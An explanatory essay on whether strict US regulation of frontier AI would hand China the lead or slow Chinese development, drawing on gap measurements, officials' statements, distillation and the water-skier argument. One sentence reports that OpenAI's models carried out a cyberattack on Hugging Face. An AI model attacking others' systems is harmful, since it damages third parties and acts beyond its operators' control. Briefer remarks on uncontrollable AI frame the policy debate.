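# Would strict US regulation of frontier AI slow Chinese AI development or weaken the reasons to race?

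## The question, the rules in dispute and the present gap

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead in building them. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) reach a similar level some months later. One of the main disputes in AI policy is whether the United States could strictly regulate its own developers without losing that lead. Strict regulation here means binding rules that can delay, limit or forbid the training or release of a frontier model.

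Concern about China has already held up much milder American measures than that. In May 2026 the White House dropped plans to sign an order on testing new models, and President Trump said he worried that it would stifle the American lead, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down, but he also treats the lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can do so. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from the passage where Amodei makes this argument.

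Strict American rules could have three results in China. Chinese developers could keep their present speed and overtake American rivals that the rules hold back. They could slow down against their will, because much of what they build depends on American models, chips and research. Or they could slow down by choice, because a restrained rival leaves Beijing less reason to race. Both kinds of slowdown can happen together, since dependence limits developers' capabilities and the race affects their motivation.

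A slower China could still catch up with the United States. Suppose it trails by seven months of progress at today's pace, and rules cut American progress to half its present speed while Chinese progress falls to three quarters. China would then gain a quarter of a month's progress every month and draw level after 28 months. Someone who cares mainly about the lead will look at the difference between the two speeds, while someone who fears the technology itself may care more that both countries have slowed.

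### Compute, drafting and open weights

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, help maintain this gap.

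Chinese models lag by less than such a large difference in compute would suggest. Part of the explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. ChinaTalk prefers a broader term, "drafting", which comes from cyclists saving effort by riding behind the leader. Drafting covers every gain a follower gets from trailing, including distillation, published methods, training data that become cheaper within months, and knowledge of which ideas have worked.

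An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their models' parameters private and sell access. No government can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore calls the risk of misuse from dangerous open-weight models "persistent and irreversible".

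### The rules in dispute

Pre-release testing requires a developer to hand a finished model to an examiner before the public can use it. Licensing adds the power to refuse release. In June 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI also had a business interest in this, because compulsory reviews suit large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

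A release delay is a required wait between finishing a model and offering it to the public. The developer can still use the model internally and train the next one, so ChinaTalk does not count a release delay as pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. Pacing rules limit what goes into a model. A government could cap a developer's training compute or restrict the use of AI systems in AI research. Restricting automated research is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

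Liability law makes developers pay for harm their models have caused. It sets no waiting period, but the prospect of large damages may persuade a company to hold a model back, so it is a borderline case of strict regulation. Disclosure duties do not count as strict regulation, because publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident takes some staff time but hardly reduces a company's lead.

The federal arrangements of 2026 are voluntary. Under Trump's 2 June executive order, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. The National Security Agency sets the threshold at which a model qualifies, using a classified test of hacking ability. According to Tom's Hardware's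 *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory. The signed text states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, and Prairie Public notes that binding rules would have to come from Congress.

The administration finalised the framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It reportedly excludes open-source models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*), and therefore most strong Chinese models. Separately, five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),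 the US government's testing centre.

It is less clear how free the companies are to refuse. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) points out that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for firms that want government contracts. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* goes further and describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", which it traces to alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Such pressure can delay a release as surely as a statute can, but the government can drop it more easily, and a company that defied it would break no licensing law.

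On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Those two are mainly disclosure laws, so the strict rules in dispute are mostly proposals, though in ChinaTalk's view American regulation is heading towards longer waits for safety testing.

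### How far behind China is

The gap is the number of months since the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is today. Measuring it requires placing models that have taken many different tests on one scale, usually with item response theory, a method from exam scoring. The method assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the test results. Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

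CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, using a scale on which each 200-point increase triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, making the gap about eight months.

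Other groups measure the gap with different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which every frontier model since 2023 has been American. It also tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and Barry measured that lag for hacking skills alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* brought AISI's cyber comparison to a wide audience. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on two general indexes a few days after its announcement in July. Raschka (2026) gives the newest figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting the days since a proprietary model first reached an open model's score.

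| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Chinese and US models, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
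| scaling01 | Epoch Capabilities Index, own estimate | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| The Decoder, on AISI | Open and closed models, cyber | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months, earlier 6 to 10 |
| Barry | Open and closed models, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Open and closed models, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The estimates differ partly because they compare different models. Comparing open with closed models is a fair proxy for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The proxy is imperfect because Alibaba's Qwen 4 is closed and Amazon's Ergo, which trailed by 177 days on Raschka's count, is open and American.

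The choice of tests matters more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, a quarter of the lag that CAISI found. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, scoring 90% against 96%, but it scored only 44% against 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can practise for them. Z.ai likewise placed its GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models based on coding tests, while CAISI found it level overall with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI is part of the US government, which is itself in the race, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw any results.

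*How far behind are open models*, an independent analysis on the forum LessWrong, also suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It cautions that people who run private tests on Chinese models often rent them from third-party hosts, and that a badly configured host lowers the score.

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails US models depend on the measure used. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to its place above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking and suggested that the American lead had collapsed. scaling01 estimated a lag of under two months using the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to short coding and agent tasks, and around five months using Epoch's method. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index and for the first time put 60% of the weight on private test sets or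 hidden answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so secrecy alone may not explain the increase.

A gap in points or percentages is different from a gap in months, and a large difference in points can amount to a short time when the frontier moves fast. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 percent in October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November the leading American model had 65 points on the rebuilt index and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47.

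The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, because Raschka's count grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. The gap of up to nine months in Tom's Hardware is a conditional forecast without a published calculation, and the article presents Barry's cyber figure as a figure for general intelligence. Most of the outside measurements from 2026 fall between three and eight months, and the private tests point to the upper half of that range.

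All of these figures are backward-looking. scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which is the relevant measure if American progress stops or nearly stops. The estimate was that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. This assumes that Chinese progress stays on trend, which American rules might change.

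### Models the public has not seen

The published figures date models by release, so they measure the public gap. The internal gap, which includes unreleased models, is probably wider. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, though scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the identical version. Anthropic then gave the model to roughly 50 organisations. The public got a model of about the same measured level, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after the staff got Mythos Preview. Chinese labs tend to release models quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, as a personal estimate. The distinction also matters when judging a release delay, because a compulsory six-month wait could shrink the public gap by up to six months while every American lab kept working at full speed.

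Nobody has settled how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a longer lead before any slowdown, and none had a clear answer. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, made of domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage. American rules would barely affect the homegrown part. Their effect on the rest depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American models and how much access they have to American hardware and research. The gap could also change if customers turn to Chinese models when American ones arrive late. Beijing's response could change it too,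 and might include reciprocal regulation, meaning rules that one country adopts in response to, or in exchange for, another's.

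## The view that strict US rules would hand China the lead

American officials who oppose strict rules argue that if China trails by only a few months, a rule that delays American developers for longer than that would put Chinese developers ahead. This argument became the government's main public answer to calls for a slowdown in September 2026, after Dario Amodei published an essay on pacing and both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

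### What officials have said

In November 2025, Trump warned that China could "easily catch" the United States unless one federal standard replaced the states' separate rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, he told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). He said the country could have guardrails but gave no specifics, according to Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". In a post the next day, he called a "STRONG AND SMART" president the only guardrail AI needs, as quoted in Boak's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).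 Before he met Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said he would leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Trump's tone softened after the November elections, in which his party lost both houses of Congress. In an interview that aired on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was open to working with Democrats, as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Eleven days later, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The two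 remarks are compatible if he accepts light rules and rejects heavy ones, but he has not said which rules he would accept.

House Speaker Mike Johnson has been more specific about what he opposes. On CNN on 13 September, he rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). He also predicted that the US would lose the race if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI. But the Associated Press reported that he accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures". Two days later, he said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge and that companies were free to slow down on their own, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

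Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who says he manages the relationship with China on AI, has repeatedly warned about China taking the lead. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported in June that he considered this the country's biggest AI risk. On 8 September Bessent said "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. A week later he told the House Financial Services Committee that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reported that he also supported one constraint on American developers at that hearing, urging Congress not to exempt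 AI labs from liability, which he called the best guarantee of safety.

Vice President JD Vance has worried that if America paused for safety, we might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." According to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend). *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, published in May 2026 by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, quotes both men in a critique of the whole argument. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has also warned that an America behind on AI would fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically.

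David Sacks, who said that every month counts, answered Amodei and Altman on 13 September with "go ahead". According to KIOS, he supported their slowing down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and told them to stop pretending they needed permission. Sacks and Johnson therefore object more to forcing labs to slow down than to the slowdown itself. But a voluntary slowdown reduces the lead as fast as a compulsory one. Their position makes sense only if they expect some American labs to keep going while others wait, which a law binding all of them would prevent.

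### The argument and the evidence for it

No official has set the case out in full, but their statements fit together as follows:

1. The American lead is only months long.
2. American rules bind only American firms.
3. Chinese firms would keep their present speed.
4. A country that loses the lead in AI may never regain it.
5. Chinese control of the most capable AI would be worse than the dangers that the rules address.

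If all five hold, a rule that outlasts the lead does more harm than good, however well Congress writes it.

The best-supported premise of this view is that the US lead is short. Most outside measurements from 2026 put the gap at three to eight months. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that Amodei, who is on the other side of the dispute, also treats the lead as the limit on any slowdown. Private tests that found a gap of well over a year would refute the premise, and a reliable comparison of unreleased models might too. However, a short lead is a stronger argument against some rules than others. A month of testing would use up far less of it than an open-ended moratorium, which is what Johnson mostly argues against.

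American law can affect Chinese developers, even though Congress cannot order a laboratory in Hangzhou to stop training a model, because Washington can set conditions for selling in the American market and for using American chips. Business Standard reported that in November the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule for advanced chips in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to restrict Chinese use of computing power abroad. If Chinese developers changed their testing to satisfy an American rule, that would be evidence against the premise that such rules do not constrain them. The premise would gain support if they ignored the rule and lost neither chips nor customers.

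Trump also told CBS that China has no guardrails, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That is too strong. Since 2023, China has required public chatbot services to undergo security assessments and register with the authorities, although those rules deal largely with content. The argument that strict US rules would hand China the lead depends on the narrower claim that no Chinese rule would slow frontier training by as much as a strict American one.

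The premise that Chinese firms would not slow down is much less secure, and some of the evidence against it comes from Bessent himself. He told the House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models", which he called stealing, and that AI runs on advanced chips, in which America has a substantial lead. Bloomberg reported that on 8 September three US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from models including Claude, Gemini and Grok. If copying on this scale explains much of China's progress, slower US development of frontier models would leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

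The best argument for this view is that Chinese developers have become good at working with fewer resources. Kumari cites Fortune's reporting that Chinese labs have reduced the computation needed for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. One measurement company found that several Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at roughly a fifth of the American cost. These achievements show skill at producing cheap models near the frontier. But the same report gives American models the advantage on the most complex tasks, and it offers no evidence of how fast Chinese developers would move with nobody ahead of them. A long American pause would be the clearest test. Steady Chinese progress during the pause would confirm the premise that China can advance without an American lead. A slowdown after Chinese developers had learned most of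 what they could from existing American models would refute it.

Trump and Bessent both speak as if the race had an end. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan openly compares it to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Arbel and Tokson answer that there is no finish line, because knowledge in this field leaks too quickly. OpenAI kept its methods mostly secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that a model could do much better by working through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek had a model of the same type four months later.

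Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because these technologies depend on factories, capital and practical know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. Frontier AI is only partly similar, because its ideas spread easily even though its data centres are hard to copy. The need for data centres favours the United States, which has 74% of the world's compute, according to a White House report that Kumari cites through Fortune. If an American rule let China take the lead, Congress could repeal it, and American developers would still have more chips. A permanent loss would therefore require either a rule that lasted for years or some process that turns a brief lead into a lasting one. The United States has led since 2023 without steadily widening the gap.

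Trump and Hegseth both claim that Chinese control would be worse, but they differ on the danger from AI itself. Trump mostly denies it, saying that critics are "bringing up things that won't happen". Serious accidents count as evidence against him, and OpenAI's models had already carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, before he said this. Hegseth accepts that AI may be imperfectly aligned but thinks that slowness is riskier, so his argument does not depend on denying the danger.

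His comparison can be expressed as an inequality. Suppose a rule raises the probability of a lasting Chinese lead by *q* and lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *s*. If the lead would do harm *D* and the catastrophe would do harm *C*, the rule makes things worse when *qD* > *sC*. For example, when *q* is ten percentage points and *s* is two, the rule is a mistake if a Chinese lead would be more than one fifth as bad as the catastrophe.

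The officials' best point concerns the size of *s*. A Chinese developer that took the lead without comparable precautions could cause the same catastrophe, so the rule might move the danger to another country without reducing it. Trump made a similar point on CBS: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Arbel and Tokson reply that a system nobody can control would be just as dangerous to the country that built it, and call the contest "a race toward a brick wall". In that case being first is worth little, and *D* matters only if the winner can control what it has built. Tests of whether developers can control their strongest models are directly relevant to this disagreement. Such tests can't settle how bad a Chinese lead would be, because that is partly a judgement about political systems.

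### Why a pause might cost more than its length

A company barred from training a model in the United States could train it elsewhere. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, warns in a commentary that overly restrictive rules could drive talent and investment abroad, possibly to rivals. If that happened, lifting the rules would not bring the people and money back at once. The commentary gives no example of AI companies or researchers leaving because of regulation. It relies instead on the example of nineteenth-century China, which resisted railways and factories and was outmatched within decades. That resistance covered whole industries for many years, so the example supports a warning about long, broad bans but provides little evidence about the effects of a few months of testing.

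Moving would also be hard for a frontier developer because most of the world's compute is in the United States. Researchers can move more easily. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and a growing share stay there to work. This trend began without strict American rules. Showing that a law made it worse would require evidence that departures rose after the law took effect, and rose more at the companies it covered than at others.

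Rules may also tighten once they exist. An agency that can delay a model for 30 days can ask for 90 after an accident, and large companies that have already paid for compliance (the amount is disputed) have less reason to want the rule repealed. Bessent fears that the large labs will capture the regulator and "stop innovation". But American AI policy has also loosened at times. Trump cancelled his predecessor's reporting requirements almost as soon as he took office, and his own order reportedly became milder during drafting. Both cases involved executive orders, and a statute is harder to undo.

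The argument is most serious if AI reaches recursive self-improvement, because progress would compound and a small lead could grow into a large difference in capability. Suppose capability doubles every *T* months in both countries and China follows *L* months behind. The American advantage is then a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). With a lead of six months and a doubling time of a year, American systems are about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, the same six-month lead would make them eight times as capable.

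If the United States paused for nine months and China did not, a six-month American lead would become a three-month lag. Chinese systems would then be about 1.2 times as capable as American ones if capability doubles every year, and about 2.8 times as capable if it doubles every two months. A pause of the same length therefore sets the United States back further when progress is fast, and a rule fixed in statute might be hard to lift when progress sped up.

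Compounding alone does not make a lead permanent. As long as both countries follow the same growth curve, the follower reaches every level the same number of months after the leader. To make a lead last, the leader has to use it, for example to attract the rival's customers and investors or to sabotage its work. Arbel and Tokson think that a lasting military victory would mean permanently disabling the other side, through conquest, destruction or threats. A leader could also pull away because it has more chips and so a steeper curve. The United States currently has that advantage, so compounding gives Americans more reason to value their lead than to expect China to keep one.

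Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the compounding will be strong. Returns to research usually diminish, and they expect hardware and electricity to limit progress. If they are right, *T* would stop shrinking and a pause would remain tolerable. The officials' view would gain support if progress kept speeding up with little extra compute as AI systems took over research, and if the gap widened between the countries that automated early and those that did not.

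Even then, the right policy would remain an open question. According to Boak, one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. When research moves faster, a month of delay means giving up more capability, but examiners also have less time to find a fault before developers build on it.

### Looser chip exports and the claim that every month counts

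Some of the people who stress the race have also wanted to sell China more of the chips it needs. This is 80,000 Hours' main reply. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, warned that China was "nanoseconds behind" and argued for selling it more Nvidia chips. Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was advising the White House. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies during that time, though Sacks says ethics officials had given their approval. If losing one month to regulation would do too much harm, it is hard to see how to justify selling chips that could save Chinese developers several months.

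Huang argues that exports keep Chinese developers on American technology. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips are not buying from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and Washington can later cut off their supply. This reasoning is coherent, but the chips help Chinese developers now, while the benefit to the United States depends on those developers still needing American chips later. Beijing is also wary of that dependence. After the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January, China told its AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. Restricting exports would not necessarily reduce American chip makers' revenue either, because Amazon, one of the largest buyers of computing hardware, expects to fall short of its customers' demand this year and next.

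Anyone who gives this answer and also warns that strict rules would hand China the lead faces a further difficulty. If Chinese developers depend on American technology enough to give Washington leverage, American decisions can slow them down, so one cannot simply assume that they would keep their speed.

The reply has less force against officials who never wanted looser exports. Bessent told Congress that keeping advanced chips from other countries is very important, and the November rule tightened access further. An official who acted on the belief that every month counts would combine light rules at home with strict export controls, which is close to what Bessent recommends. The reply is also more about the speakers than about whether their premises are true, and people question the motives of every side in this debate. Sacks says that the labs want to slow down partly because they fear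 product-liability claims, while Chinese commentators quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) see both American camps as protecting their country's dominance.

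## The view that US restraint would slow China or weaken its reasons to race

People who expect strict American rules to slow China often combine two separate arguments, one about Chinese dependence on American progress and one about each country's fear of the other. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), first published in The Conversation, argues that a slower America would force China to slow down, and that Chinese leaders have their own worries about uncontrolled AI and might agree to joint rules. A slower America could slow China even if Beijing wanted to win at any cost, and Chinese leaders could agree to joint rules even if their developers needed nothing from the United States.

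### The water-skier and the speedboat

The same essay credits the best-known version of the dependence argument to Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water-skier behind it. If the boat slows down, the skier does too. Hindustan Times carried a longer version in autumn 2026, which adds that a skier may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On this view, Chinese developers can narrow the gap for a while but cannot take the lead.

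The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese developers get a large part of their progress from American models, methods and data.
2. They need a steady supply of new American advances, because each one teaches them only so much.
3. They could not quickly replace that supply with work of their own.
4. An American slowdown would therefore slow China without letting it overtake.

Most of the support for the first premise comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Frontier developers have no stronger model to copy and have used up most of the text on the internet, so they increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Hindustan Times, American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for this and related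 techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A Chinese developer can skip much of this expensive trial and error by training on the American models' answers.

Chinese developers also depend on American labs in ways that don't involve copying outputs. The newsletter AI Under Heaven quotes a source who believes that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The company had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before its head, Liang Wenfeng, saw ChatGPT and decided that language models were a good bet. This is one anonymous account, but no security measure can remove the benefit it describes, because anyone can see which American products succeed. A developer with few chips saves a lot of computing power by not testing the ideas that fail.

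ChinaTalk draws the most direct policy conclusion, which is that if China gains less from following American progress when that progress slows, the United States can regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with Beijing first. This responds to the officials' premise that Chinese firms would keep their present speed.

### An older version of the argument

Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) had already argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs, that if innovation slackened elsewhere, Chinese work on language models would probably slow too, "like a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream". They were replying to warnings like that of Sam Altman, who had told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry enough for China to make faster progress.

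The article's estimate of the US lead is out of date. It said that China trailed by "years, not months", and reported that Chinese researchers put the gap at two or three years at least. Most measurements from 2026 put it at three to eight months. The article notes that American officials overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles during the Cold War, but it underestimated how quickly China would catch up. The mistake matters because, with a lead of several years, the United States could stay ahead through a long regulatory delay even if China did not slow down. With a lead of a few months, the case for acting alone depends much more on China's dependence on the United States.

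The claim about hardware has held up better. The three authors found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) still describes many Chinese developers as "compute-poor", and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But this shortage has held Chinese models back less than the three authors' article suggested.

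Chinese AI laboratories still depend on American research, but the dependence is now mutual. A 2023 account described Chinese laboratories that mostly reproduced and adjusted work from abroad. Since then, DeepSeek has made original advances in efficiency, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built its R1 model, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress.

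The three authors also expected regulation to significantly impede Chinese AI development. Draft rules from April 2023 would have required developers to verify that their models' output and training material were true. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the final version, published that July, dropped this requirement and a general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and political content rules. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2026) credits Beijing's approach to governing AI with allowing innovation to continue. Chinese rules have therefore slowed development less than the three authors expected, partly because the government softened them.

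Their main forecast, that China was not about to surge ahead, has been correct so far. But this only weakly supports the slipstream claim, because American developers kept accelerating, and nobody has yet seen how a Chinese developer responds when the leader slows down for a year.

### Whether a follower could take the lead

*Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception*, a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, asks why American companies don't all stop work if China would then lose its momentum. That misreads the argument, which predicts that both countries would slow down and gives no single company a reason to stop while its American competitors continue. The more serious objection is that good ideas now come from several places. As evidence, the article notes that Chinese models process more text than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives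 developers access to many models. This shows that Chinese models are popular and cheap, but not that their makers could lead. The article also concedes that the United States is ahead in computing power and in certain frontier models.

OpenAI is a better counter-example. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. Arbel and Tokson recall that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, built on the design and overtook Google. It was able to do so because it added original work to what it had borrowed. *AI Under Heaven* gives the opposite example, taken from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, of a Soviet official who gave engineers a smuggled American microchip and ordered them to copy it exactly. Miller argues that this strategy kept the Soviet industry permanently in second place.

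A small model shows what separates the two cases. Suppose Chinese developers could make *h* months of progress per month on their own, measured at today's American pace, and gain more from drafting the further behind they are:

Chinese speed = *h* + *k* × gap

Here *k* measures how much they learn from each month of distance. If American speed is *a*, the gap settles at (*a* − *h*)/*k*, the point at which both countries move equally fast. With a gap of seven months, *a* equal to 1 and *h* equal to 0.3, *k* must be 0.1. Rules that cut American speed to 0.5 would then also cut Chinese speed to 0.5, and the American lead would shrink to two months of progress. If *h* is instead 0.6, the same rules would slow China only to 0.6, and it would draw level after a little over two years and then move ahead.

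In both cases China slows when the US does. China can overtake only if rules push American speed below what Chinese developers could manage alone. Under a complete halt, *a* is zero, so any homegrown progress would eventually be enough. With *h* at 0.3, China would draw level in about a year. The water-skier argument, which some people use to defend both a moderate slowdown and a moratorium, therefore supports the slowdown much better.

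The real value of *h* is hard to observe while Chinese developers can learn from American ones. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, comes closest to testing it. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI division to stop distilling anyone else's models. AI Under Heaven gives two reported reasons. According to The Information, he wanted to avoid angering the White House. LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, paraphrased him as saying that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, and that it would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but hardly surpass the frontier.

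Liang Wenfeng had expressed a similar fear in July 2024, warning that without more originality "China will forever be a follower". Zhang's order was also less of a change than it sounds, because ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products only until 2023, when it banned distilling models whose parameters are private.

Zhang admitted that refusing to distil was making ByteDance fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. That supports the dependence argument, since a rich company with many capable engineers lost ground when it gave up one way of learning from the leading laboratories' models. But ByteDance has other revenue and can afford to offer weaker models while it builds its own research. If that works, its speed will depend less on American laboratories, and an American slowdown could give it a chance to take the lead.

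The two reported reasons also imply different degrees of US influence. If Zhang was worried about the White House, Washington already has some influence over how Chinese companies train their models, but if he wanted to surpass the frontier, American pressure mattered little. He may well have had both reasons, and LatePost's version is a paraphrase.

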